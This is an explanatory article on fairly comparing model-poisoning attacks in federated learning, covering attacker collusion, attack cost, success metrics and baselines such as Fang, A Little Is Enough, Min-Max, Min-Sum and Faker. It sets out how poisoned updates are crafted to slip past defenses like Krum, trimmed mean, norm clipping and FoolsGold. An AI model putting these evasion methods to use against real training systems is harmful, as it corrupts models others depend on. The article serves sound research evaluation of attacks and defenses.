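# Comparing model-poisoning attacks fairly in federated learning: attacker collusion, attack cost and success metrics

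## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and what a comparison must hold equal

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into a new shared model. Google uses the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

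In federated learning, the data never leaves the clients, so the server cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Someone who controls a few clients can send any update they like, which researchers call model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training data, and the client trains on it as usual. Most papers that propose a new attack include a table in which it beats older ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defenses, and they criticize most earlier studies for testing attacks and defenses in isolation, often with inconsistent configurations. Whether one attack is stronger than another depends on what the experimenters let each of them use.

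### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical round roughly as follows.

1. The server picks some or all of the clients and broadcasts the current global model $w$ to them.
2. Client $i$ trains that model further on its own dataset $D_i$, reaches a local model $w_i$, and sends back the difference $g_i = w_i - w$.
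3. The server combines the updates into one global update $g$. The formula it uses is the aggregation rule.
4. The server sets $w \leftarrow w + \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is a step size, and the next round begins.

The ordinary aggregation rule is federated averaging, which weights each client by its amount of data:

$$g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i, \qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i|.$$

A client can gain extra weight by lying about how much data it has. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives every client the same weight, $1/n$, as many security papers do.

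Averaging offers no protection in principle. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a linear combination of the updates tolerates even one Byzantine participant, meaning one that may send arbitrary values. An attacker who can see everybody else's updates can make the equal-weight average of $n$ updates equal $v$ by sending $n v$ minus the sum of the others. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, study a cruder attack that doesn't require seeing the other updates. To replace the global model $w$ with its own model $w^*$, the attacker sends $\beta(w^* - w)$, with the boost factor $\beta$ chosen to cancel the averaging. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the result is close to $w^*$. However, the boost makes the attacker's update conspicuously long.

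### The defenses that recur

Most defenses replace the average with a rule that malicious updates can't shift as easily. Under Krum, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbors, where $f$ is the largest number of malicious clients it expects, and adopts the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, but papers define it differently. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, scores all the updates once and averages the $m$ best. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a server that picks one update with Krum, removes it, and runs Krum again on the remainder. An attack that beats Multi-Krum in one paper may therefore have faced a different rule from the one used in another.

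Median and trimmed mean work on each model parameter separately. The median rule takes the middle of the submitted values. Trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the other $n - 2k$, so $k$ has to be at least the number of malicious clients.

In norm clipping, the server shrinks any update whose length (norm) exceeds a threshold $M$ to length $M$. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) describes a version in which the server discards the update instead. Sun and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent when the attacker knows $M$, since the attacker will then never send an update longer than $M$. In their handwriting-recognition experiments, about 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2 in most rounds, and a threshold of 3 mitigated the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task.

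In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server trains a reference update $g_0$ on its own small, clean dataset. It then weights each client's update by the cosine of its angle to $g_0$, sets negative weights to zero, and rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ before averaging. FLAME (Nguyen and colleagues) needs no reference dataset. The server clusters the updates by direction, drops the outliers, clips the remaining updates to that round's median length, and adds random noise to the average.

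*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are many accounts run by one attacker. FoolsGold lowers the influence of clients whose updates keep pointing in suspiciously similar directions.

### Two goals and two settings

An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. A backdoor attack leaves general performance intact but makes the model misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen, for example by labeling green cars with a small visual mark as birds. Avent and colleagues point out that the two overlap, since a backdoor triggered by a feature that every test image has is effectively an untargeted attack.

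Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are the greater concern. Nguyen and colleagues dismiss untargeted attacks, arguing that a server can defeat them by checking how well the submitted models perform. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer, in effect, that a modest loss of accuracy goes unnoticed, because a company whose model reaches 80% has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%. Both can be right, because a check that catches a badly damaged model will miss a slightly worse one. FLAME and FoolsGold grew out of work on targeted attacks, while Krum and trimmed mean grew out of work on arbitrary failures, so a table that mixes the two families partly tests defenses on problems they weren't designed for.

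The setting matters at least as much as the goal. In cross-silo learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 organizations, such as hospitals or banks, and nearly all of them take part in every round. In cross-device learning, the clients are up to ten billion phones or other devices. The server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and a given phone will probably take part only once.

When only a sample of clients trains in each round, the number of attackers in a round depends on the sample size as well as the malicious fraction (malicious clients divided by all clients). Sun and colleagues had 30 clients train in each round. With 3.3% of clients malicious, one attacker appeared per round on average. With 0.33%, one appeared every ten rounds on average, and the backdoor was much weaker. They also found that attacks worked slightly better when attackers appeared on a fixed schedule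 than when they appeared at random. Putting exactly one attacker in every round therefore slightly favors the attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report that earlier work on untargeted attacks used 50 to 100 clients, selected all of them in each round and made 20% to 50% of them malicious. They argue that for model poisoning in a real cross-device system the fraction should be 0.01% or less. At that level, even with plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%, because in most rounds the server picks no malicious client. This is consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues, which concerns a Byzantine participant who is present in the round. But a simulation in which 50 clients, ten of them malicious, take part in every round resembles a consortium of banks, even if the paper describes a network of phones.

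### The attacker's resources as separate switches

Two attacks can share a goal, a dataset and a defense and still run on very different supplies. At least five resources vary independently.

| Resource | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | One | A fixed share of all clients |
| Knowledge of the aggregation rule | None | The rule and its thresholds |
| Sight of honest updates | Only the global model, as every client receives it | Every honest client's update |
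| Communication among attackers | None | Free exchange during the round |
| Computation | One pass of arithmetic on the client's own update | Repeated search against a copy of the defense |

Two attacks that use the same number of malicious clients may still not be comparable, because malicious clients come in two kinds. A compromised client is a genuine participant that the attacker has taken over, so the attacker has real data and an honest update to start from. A fake client is one the attacker has created, and it has no genuine data. Fake clients also increase the total number of clients, so taking over 20 clients out of 100 gives a malicious fraction of 20%, while adding 20 fake clients to 100 real ones gives 16.7%.

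A comparison must also account for what the attacker can see of honest clients' updates, because every client learns something about them from the global model. Fung and colleagues note that an attacker who receives the global model each round can work out the total change across all clients, but not what any single honest client sent. In the stronger setting, the attacker sees the individual updates.

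Papers usually group these resources together. *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels. An attacker with "full knowledge" has the aggregation rule and the data and models of all clients. An attacker with "partial knowledge" has the rule, but the data and models of only the compromised clients. An attacker with "no knowledge" lacks the rule but still has the data and models of all the compromised clients. Moving from full to partial knowledge therefore removes access to honest updates, and moving from partial to none removes knowledge of the rule, but neither step removes communication between compromised clients. A "no knowledge" attacker who holds the local models of ten compromised clients in one place has, for practical purposes, ten clients that communicate with each other.

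Attackers described as "limited" can differ widely in what they know and whether they collude. Shejwalkar and colleagues limit their attacker to the data of compromised clients, but assume that those clients can collude and exchange both data and updates. Wang and colleagues concentrate on a single malicious client that knows the defense but cannot see honest clients' models. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) allows many malicious clients, but they do not know the aggregation rule, see honest updates or communicate with each other. Zhang and colleagues make such differences clearer with a table that has separate columns for knowledge of honest updates, other attackers' updates and the defense, though it does not record how much computation an attack needs.

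The computation an attack requires depends on how the malicious clients communicate. Mouri and colleagues describe the usual colluding procedure, in which one malicious client builds the poisoned update and sends it to the others, who submit the same update or one very close to it. A study that reports total time and a study that reports per-device attack time (the time one malicious client needs to build one poisoned update, excluding ordinary local training) would give quite different figures for the same attack.

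### Three degrees of collusion, and what does not count

Avent and colleagues distinguish three cases. Non-colluding participants cannot coordinate. Cross-update collusion allows clients from past rounds to coordinate with clients in later rounds, for instance by passing on what the server did with an earlier poisoned update. Within-update collusion allows clients in the same round to coordinate their updates before sending them.

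How much each degree of collusion helps an attacker depends on the setting. A bank that takes part in every round already has information from the previous one, but a phone that the server selects only once has to get information about earlier rounds from another device.

Communication between compromised clients helps the attacker in two ways within a round. First, it gives a better estimate of what honest updates look like. If clients hold similar data, the error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so twenty compromised clients who pool their honest updates have less than a quarter of the error of one client working alone. The estimate is valuable against defenses that reject outliers, because the attacker wants to send updates that differ from honest ones as much as possible without being rejected.

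The second is division of labor. When the server picks several attackers in the same round, Sun and colleagues assume that they coordinate and split the boosted update evenly. This is a substantial assumption, because each attacker has to know how many others were picked that round. Three attackers who did not know would each send the full boosted update, and under plain averaging the model would overshoot its target by a factor of about three.

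Malicious clients can share a goal without colluding. Suppose an attacker infects a thousand phones with the same malware, designed to push the model in a certain direction. The phones all run code written before training, but what each phone observes during training stays on that phone, and none receives information from another while it builds its update. For the purposes of a comparison, they are therefore non-colluding. Mouri and colleagues base their formal definition on the same distinction between what is shared before training and what is observed during it.

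Similarity between updates is not evidence that attackers communicated. FoolsGold relies on the observation that clients with a common malicious objective send more similar updates than honest clients do. The shared objective is enough to produce this similarity, and clients that do communicate could coordinate to make their updates less alike. To tell whether an attack involves collusion, we have to check the inputs each client uses to compute its update, because the updates alone don't show this.

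### How researchers score an attack

Four measures recur:

- Error rate is the share of test examples that the global model gets wrong.
- Attack impact is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it, in percentage points.
- Acceptance rate is the share of rounds in which the defense lets the poisoned updates through.
- Backdoor success rate is the share of trigger-bearing inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

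Error rate and attack impact are easy to convert into each other when a paper reports the baseline. Cao and colleagues report that an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 0.10 to 0.90, an attack impact of 80 percentage points. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, measure impact by comparing the best accuracy the model reaches at any point in training with and without the attack, so an attack that let the model peak and then ruined it would score close to zero.

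Papers use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Wang and colleagues use it for how often an attack gets past the defense, and report 100% for their own attack. Fung and colleagues use it for the share of handwritten 1s that the final model classifies as 7s. In their small demonstration, with ten honest clients and no defense, one malicious client achieved 35.9% and two achieved 96.2%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Poisoned updates can pass the defense every time and do little harm, so the two rates are not comparable, and the choice of metric can change which attack ranks first.

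### Adaptive attacks and adaptive defenses

The word "adaptive" is also ambiguous, because it means different things for attacks and defenses. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense it faces. Cao and colleagues made one for FLTrust by putting FLTrust's formula into a general attack framework and searching for the malicious updates that would push the result furthest in the wrong direction. An adaptive defense changes its threshold, rule or checks in response to the updates it receives. FLAME is adaptive in this sense because the server recomputes the clipping length each round as the median length of that round's updates. *DOPA* (2025), a paper on backdoors planted by a single client, accordingly calls FLAME an "adaptive defense", but runs norm clipping with fixed thresholds of 1.0 and 0.1.

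Whether an attack is adaptive is independent of whether the defense is. Sun and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on a non-adaptive defense when they told the attacker the fixed threshold $M$. Avent and colleagues use "adaptability" in another sense, to mean that an attacker can change its parameters during training, whether or not it knows the defense.

Attackers also gain more from communicating with each other when the defense is adaptive. They can learn a fixed threshold once, but they can only estimate one computed from the current round's updates, and they will usually estimate it better if they pool their honest updates.

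### An invented example

Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained by ten clients, three of them malicious. The seven honest clients send 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The three malicious clients would have sent 7, 10 and 13 if they had trained honestly. The server takes the median of the ten values it receives, discards any value more than 4 away from the median, and averages the rest. If all ten clients are honest, the average is 10.

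The attackers want to lower that answer. Attack A estimates the center of the honest updates and submits a value 3 below it. Attack B makes the same estimate but submits a value 4 below it.

A research team lets the clients in attack A share their honest updates. They pool 7, 10 and 13, estimate the center at 10, and all send 7. The median is now 9, the server keeps every value, and the average falls to 9.1. The team runs attack B with clients that work alone. Each takes its own honest update as the center, so they send 3, 6 and 9. The server discards the 3, and the other nine values average about 9.44. A has moved the model by 0.90 and B by 0.56, so the team reports that A is the stronger attack.

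The full set of results looks like this:

| Drop in the server's answer | Clients work alone | Clients pool their updates |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Attack B | 0.56 | 1.20 |

B wins in both columns. The team used the same server, data, metric and number of malicious clients in each run, but it got the ranking backwards because it compared the top right cell with the bottom left.

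## The standard colluding attacks: what Fang, A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum assume

Researchers who compare real attacks can easily repeat the invented team's mistake, because the attacks they usually take as baselines assume pooled information. Four of these baselines appear in nearly every later comparison. The earliest is A Little Is Enough, named after the 2019 paper by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg. Nine months later, *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks on Krum, trimmed mean and median that other authors call "Fang". *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) added Min-Max and Min-Sum. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still includes A Little Is Enough, Min-Max and Min-Sum among its test attacks.

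### How the attacks build an update

In A Little Is Enough, the attacker starts from the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest. For each model parameter $j$ it computes their mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Every malicious client then sends the same vector, with entries

$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j,$$

where $z$ is one number that depends on how many clients there are and how many are malicious. The shift is small enough to sit among the honest values, but all the malicious clients apply it to every parameter in every round. The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule.

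In the attack by Fang and colleagues, the attacker estimates whether each parameter of the global model would rise or fall this round without an attack, and pushes it the other way. Against Krum, the attacker takes the current global model, moves every parameter a distance $\lambda$ in the opposite direction to its estimated change, and looks for the largest $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects the resulting model. The other malicious clients send models within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that one, so that it has close neighbors and a low Krum score.

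Fang et al. use a different algorithm against trimmed mean and median. If a parameter would fall without the attack, the malicious clients send values slightly above the highest honest one. If it would rise, they send values slightly below the lowest. An attacker who cannot see the honest extremes assumes the honest values are normally distributed and draws values between three and four standard deviations from the compromised clients' mean.

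Each version targets a particular aggregation rule, so an attacker who doesn't know the rule has to guess. On a simple digit classifier, the Krum version raised the error rate from 0.14 to 0.70 when the server used Krum, but only from 0.12 to 0.15 when it used trimmed mean. The trimmed-mean version had no effect on Krum.

For Min-Max, the attacker averages the honest updates $g_i$ it can see into $\bar g$, picks a harmful direction $p$, and sends $\bar g + \gamma p$ with the largest $\gamma$ that satisfies

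$$\max_i \lVert \bar g + \gamma p - g_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert.$$

Under Min-Max, the poisoned update may be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Sum instead adds up the poisoned update's squared distances to all the honest updates, and this total may not exceed the largest such total for any honest update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also built separate attacks tailored to each aggregation rule.

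| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the malicious clients pool | Do all send the same update? | Does the attacker know the aggregation rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | The malicious clients' own honest updates | Those updates, to get a mean and a spread | Yes | No |
| Fang, Krum version | Partial knowledge: data and models of compromised clients. Full knowledge: those of every client | Honest models, then the crafted model | Almost: all lie within $\varepsilon$ of one model | Yes, or guesses one |
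| Fang, trimmed-mean and median version | As in the Krum version | Honest models | No: each draws its values at random from the same narrow interval | Yes, or guesses one |
| Min-Max and Min-Sum | The malicious clients' own honest updates, or every client's | Honest updates, then the crafted update | Yes | No |

The papers mostly treat "the attacker" as one party that holds everything its clients hold, so they don't describe how the clients share it. This assumption also matters for fake clients. Fang and colleagues allow the attacker to inject fake devices, but their partial-knowledge attack starts from models trained honestly on the compromised devices' data, which a fake device doesn't have. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), which uses fake clients in its own attack, lists dependence on genuine clients' updates or data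 among the limitations of earlier attacks.

Later authors also disagree about what *A Little Is Enough* requires. Baruch and colleagues call it "non-omniscient" because their algorithm takes only the corrupted workers' parameters as input. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that it assumes complete knowledge of the honest gradients, and Zhang and colleagues classify it as "omniscient". The original experiments didn't settle the matter, and a NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper complained that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious workers were omniscient. The published abstract uses the phrase "colluding workers", which is the most accurate short description because the attack can run without any honest client's update, but the malicious clients have to share theirs with each other.

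### Full and partial knowledge in the original experiments

Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. All 100 took part in every round. Each cell below gives the error rate with no attack, with an attacker who has partial knowledge and with one who has full knowledge. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CH-MNIST contains images of tissue.

| Model and data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
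|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST digits | 0.14 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.52 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Neural network, MNIST digits | 0.11 / 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.06 / 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.28 / 0.32 |
| Neural network, Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 / 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Neural network, CH-MNIST | 0.29 / 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.57 / 0.63 |

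In every row of the table, partial-knowledge attacks against Krum did most of the damage that full-knowledge attacks did. Against trimmed mean, they did about a quarter of it with logistic regression on MNIST and all of it on CH-MNIST. The gap between partial and full knowledge also depends on which model the server keeps. The table reports results for the last model, where the gap for the neural network trained on MNIST with the median rule is 4 percentage points. When the server instead kept the best model from the whole run, the gap was 21 points, with error rates of 0.11 under partial knowledge and 0.32 under full knowledge.

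"A Little Is Enough" did not compare full with partial attacker knowledge. In its CIFAR10 test, with 20% of workers malicious and $z = 1$, accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 45% under trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, because the model reached only 59.6% without an attack. Averaging held up best because the honest majority diluted such a small shift.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ran all four attacks with 20% of clients malicious, first letting the attacker see the honest clients' updates and then only those of its own clients. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points for each case, in that order. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing.

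| Attack | CIFAR10, Krum | CIFAR10, trimmed mean | FEMNIST, Krum | FEMNIST, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | 21.8 → 19.8 | 15.8 → 12.9 | 18.3 → 1.9 | 7.2 → 7.9 |
| A Little Is Enough | 9.9 → 18.1 | 22.8 → 19.4 | 0.9 → 0.2 | 19.1 → 14.4 |
| Min-Max | 17.4 → 13.7 | 41.6 → 38.7 | 0.1 → 1.1 | 29.7 → 24.7 |
| Min-Sum | 30.1 → 30.2 | 33.5 → 27.9 | 9.8 → 8.0 | 26.8 → 25.2 |

Most of the losses are small, and in a few cells the attacker did better with less information. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute these reversals to chance, since they retrained from scratch for each setting and averaged only three runs. A Little Is Enough did 8.2 points better against Krum with less information, so differences of a few points between attacks in this table don't mean much. The collapse of Fang's attack against Krum on FEMNIST is too large to dismiss in the same way. Krum adopts a single update,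 and when clients differ as much as individual writers do, an attacker with ten or so compromised clients may be unable to predict well which update Krum will pick.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared attacks that know the aggregation rule only with others that know it, but they did not equalize the choice of direction. For their own attacks, they picked the best of three directions on each dataset, while Fang's attack kept its fixed direction, the reversed sign of each parameter's change. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR10, their tailored attack had an impact of 36.8 points with its best direction and 16.3 with the reversed-sign direction. Fang's attack had an impact of 11 to 13 points there, so most of the gap between the two attacks came from the direction.

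The effect of these attacks also depends on how long clients train locally. In these experiments each client sent a gradient from a single batch. *FedReview* (2024) reports that in practical federated learning, where clients train for longer before reporting, Min-Max and Min-Sum are ineffective even if the server has no defense. When the harmful direction is the reverse of the average honest update $\bar g$, the attacker sends $-\lambda \bar g$, where $\lambda = \gamma/\lVert \bar g\rVert - 1$. The differences between clients limit $\gamma$, and longer training makes $\lVert \bar g\rVert$ large compared with those differences, which lowers $\lambda$. With 20% of clients malicious and plain averaging, $\lambda$ has to reach 4 just to cancel out the other 80%.

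### What pooling supplies

None of these comparisons measures the value of collusion, because the attacker with partial knowledge still pools the updates of all its clients. Simple statistics suggest that this omits the larger part of the effect.

Suppose again that the clients hold similar data, and that their honest values for one parameter have standard deviation $\sigma$. Attackers who pool $m$ values typically miss the average of the 80 honest clients, which itself varies a little, by

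$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{m} + \tfrac{1}{80}}.$$

A client working alone has an error of 1.01 standard deviations. Pooling among twenty clients reduces the error to 0.25, and seeing every honest update reduces it to zero. Pooling therefore removes three quarters of the error, and an experiment that compares partial with full knowledge measures only the effect of removing the last quarter.

Fang and colleagues have some direct evidence that pooling more updates helps the attacker. With a fifth of clients compromised, their partial-knowledge attacker correctly guessed the direction of change for 72% of the parameters when there were 50 clients and 76% when there were 100, compared with 50% for random guessing.

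The spread between clients is harder to replace than the mean, because a single update contains no information about it. Taken literally, most of the baselines stop being attacks when one client runs them alone:

- In A Little Is Enough, the standard deviation of one value is zero or undefined, so there is nothing to multiply by $z$.
- In Min-Max and Min-Sum, the largest distance between honest updates is zero, which forces $\gamma$ to zero. The client sends its honest update.
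- In Fang's partial-knowledge attack on trimmed mean and median, the interval between three and four standard deviations shrinks to the client's own value.

Of these attacks, only Fang's Krum version still gives a lone client a direction to push in, and that client has just one honest update to test against. Anyone who runs the baselines without communication must therefore supply a substitute for the spread between clients' updates, and the result will depend partly on how good the substitute is. For example, a client could train several times on different parts of its own data, but that shows how much its own updates vary, which matches the variation between clients only if they all hold similar data. Mouri and colleagues designed an attack for clients that never communicate, and they estimate its scale from the sequence of global models that every client receives.

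Pooling also helps attackers less when the clients' data differ. Twenty compromised phones in one city give a precise estimate of the average update from phones in that city, but this may be far from the average for the whole country.

### The bound in A Little Is Enough

The number $z$ shows more exactly what the attackers gain from acting together. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and they want a value above the honest mean to become the median. They need 51 of the 100 values to be at or above theirs. They supply 20, so 31 of the 80 honest values must be higher, and the other 49 can be lower. The attackers therefore place their value at the 49/80 quantile of the honest values, above about 61% of them. In a normal distribution, that point is 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, so $z$ is 0.29.

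For $n$ clients of which $m$ are malicious, the general rule is

$$\Phi(z) = \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - m},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the half brackets mean rounding down. With 100 clients the numerator is always 49.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Quantile | Allowed shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49/99 | none (−0.01) |
| 10 | 49/90 | 0.11 |
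| 20 | 49/80 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 49/70 | 0.52 |
| 40 | 49/60 | 0.90 |

A single attacker would need 50 of the 99 honest clients to have values beyond its own, so it cannot move its value away from the mean.

Zhang and colleagues use this form of the rule, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers gave an equivalent one. The February 2019 version divides by all $n$ clients instead of only the honest ones. With 20 attackers, that gives 69/100 and a shift of 0.50, which is too large because only about 25 of the 80 honest clients would lie beyond the attackers' value.

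The formula needs only two counts. The attacker can write both into its malware before training starts, so a client can know that it is one of 20 without seeing anything the other 19 send. A client that works alone lacks $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but setting $m = 1$ for it would be a mistake, because its accomplices still send poisoned updates that count toward the majority.

Mouri and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that attackers get past robust rules more easily when they coordinate their updates. We can calculate the benefit for the median. Suppose that each of the 20 malicious clients knows $\sigma$, takes its own honest value as the mean, and adds 0.29 standard deviations. Their values are then as scattered as the honest ones, and the median of all 100 clients moves by about 0.06 standard deviations on average. If they instead share enough information to all send the same value, 0.29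 standard deviations above the honest mean, the median moves by 0.29. Under plain averaging, both attacks would move the result by the same 0.06, so the benefit comes from placing identical values where the median will land on them.

Clients can in principle submit identical values without communicating. They all receive the same global models, so they could apply the same formula to the change since the last round. However, they would be targeting the honest updates from the previous round, not the current ones.

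In practice, researchers often ignore the bound. In an example with 24 malicious workers out of 50, Baruch and colleagues' formula allows a shift of 1.75, and they chose shifts of up to 1.5 to leave some margin. They then ran the MNIST experiment at 1.5 with only 12 malicious workers out of 51, where the corrected formula allows 0.36. The attack still did damage, because staying within the bound only makes the attacker's value likely to become the median, and a rule such as Krum may accept an update well outside it. But $z$ now varies between papers. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* fixes it at 1.5. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr computed it from the numbers of clients, and for their CIFAR10 setup, with 10 malicious clients out of 50, the corrected formula gives 0.25. They attribute the attack's weak results to how little noise it adds. The shift used for the same baseline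 can therefore differ by a factor of six between two papers.

### Why some of the attacks search

A Little Is Enough is quick to compute because it has a closed form. The attacker needs only one pass over the pooled updates to compute a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter, and looks up $z$.

Fang's Krum version has no such formula, since Krum either selects the crafted model or doesn't, and the attacker can only find out by trying. The attacker starts with $\lambda$ at an upper bound and halves it until the attacker's own copy of Krum selects the crafted model or $\lambda$ drops below 0.00001. From a starting value of 1, that can take 17 halvings. With partial knowledge, if the search fails, the attacker adds another copy of the crafted model to the pool and searches again. The version for trimmed mean and median involves no search, so a running time for "Fang" means little unless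 the paper names the version.

Fang's attacker stops at the first $\lambda$ that works, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's goes back up in ever smaller steps until it is close to the largest $\gamma$ that the condition allows. They credit part of their advantage over Fang to this more thorough search, so some of the extra strength comes from extra computation.

Min-Max and Min-Sum use the same trial-and-error procedure, with each trial comparing distances instead of running the server's rule. Once the attacker has fixed the direction $p$, the condition for each honest update is a quadratic inequality in $\gamma$, which the attacker could solve directly instead of searching. Min-Max would still require the distance between every pair of pooled updates. With 20 clients, that is 190 distances, each computed over every model parameter. A slow Min-Max may therefore be partly due to its implementation.

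Choosing the direction also takes computation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose that the attacker first try each direction in a small simulated federated system, with 20 honest and 4 malicious clients in their MNIST example. This requires several complete training runs before the real attack begins, and timing only the poisoning step would leave them out.

### When identical updates give the attackers away

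Submitting identical models helps the attackers against Krum and the median, but Fang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 instead of zero because a server could easily detect the copies. They also found that the attack on Krum did more damage the smaller $\varepsilon$ was, so making the models differ weakens that attack.

A distance of 0.01 would defeat a check for exact duplicates but probably not FoolsGold, which penalizes updates that point in similar directions. If the crafted update has length 1 and every copy lies within 0.01 of it, the cosine between any two copies is at least 0.9998. Against such a defense, twenty clients that each start from their own honest update might do better than twenty that pool theirs, even though their attacks are less accurately aimed.

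Baruch and colleagues respond that FoolsGold relies on honest clients having different data. In the distributed training they study, each worker gets a random share of one dataset, so honest updates also resemble each other and similarity doesn't identify the attackers. In a network of hospitals with very different patients, the attackers' copied updates would stand out.

If colluding clients instead coordinate to make their updates less alike, the effect on the attack depends on the aggregation rule. Plain averaging gives the same result as long as the sum of their updates stays the same, so the attack is just as strong. Krum favors updates that have close neighbors, so spreading the poisoned updates apart makes each one less likely to be selected.

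## Faker (2023): independent attackers against colluding ones, timed on one device

Most of the standard baseline attacks have almost no information to use when a client runs them alone. Wang and colleagues designed Faker for a client acting alone and compared it with two attacks whose clients may pool information, which they label LA (by Fang and colleagues) and MB (from *Manipulating the Byzantine* by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr). Since only the baselines allow collusion, Wang and colleagues timed every attack on a single device "to ensure a fair comparison". Against Krum on MNIST digits, building a poisoned model took 5.812 seconds with LA, 5.064 with MB and 0.827 with Faker.

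Wang and colleagues posted these figures in a preprint in October 2023. The CV of the first author, Zhilin Wang, lists a 2024 version in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*.

### How a Faker client builds its model

A Faker client first trains a local model $w_i$ honestly. It then multiplies each of the model's $J$ parameters by a positive number, so that parameter $j$ becomes $\alpha_{i,j} w_{i,j}$. It tries to choose multipliers that change the model as much as possible while the server still accepts it.

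The client can't see the models the server will compare with its own, so it uses its honest model in their place. Against norm clipping, the poisoned model can't have a larger norm than the honest one. Against Krum, the poisoned model must be closer to the honest model than the last global model is. The client therefore needs to know the defense, its own model and the last global model, but nothing from other clients.

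The client fixes all but one of the $J$ multipliers and calculates the last from a formula, rather than searching over all of them. It also sorts the multipliers into $T$ groups, and those in the same group share one value. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues used two groups, with one layer of the network (for example the output layer) in the first and everything else in the second. By their account, LA and MB use a single multiplier for the whole model but find it by trial and error.

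### The protocol and the times

The simulation ran on a desktop with an Nvidia GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card. It had 100 clients, all of which trained in every round. For the timings, 20 of them were malicious, and each client held images from five of the ten classes. LA and MB searched with a threshold of $10^{-5}$, and their clients could collude. Faker clients did not know about each other.

Wang and colleagues tested DiverseFL and ShieldFL as well as Krum, norm clipping, FLTrust and FLAME. In DiverseFL, the server trains a clean reference model and rejects client models that point away from it or have an abnormal length. In ShieldFL, the server compares the directions of the clients' models several times to identify malicious ones.

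The table gives the time in seconds to launch each attack from one device, in the order Faker / LA / MB.

| Defense | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.827 / 5.812 / 5.064 | 6.234 / 40.632 / 39.115 | 4.242 / 7.254 / 7.143 |
| Norm clipping | 0.015 / 0.026 / 0.022 | 0.083 / 0.142 / 0.122 | 0.093 / 0.682 / 0.136 |
| FLTrust | 0.015 / 0.089 / 0.070 | 0.016 / 0.129 / 0.124 | 0.030 / 0.069 / 0.067 |
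| FLAME | 0.183 / 0.231 / 0.211 | 0.336 / 0.443 / 0.486 | 0.245 / 0.568 / 0.435 |
| DiverseFL | 0.214 / 0.258 / 0.374 | 0.173 / 0.474 / 0.264 | 0.225 / 1.322 / 0.353 |
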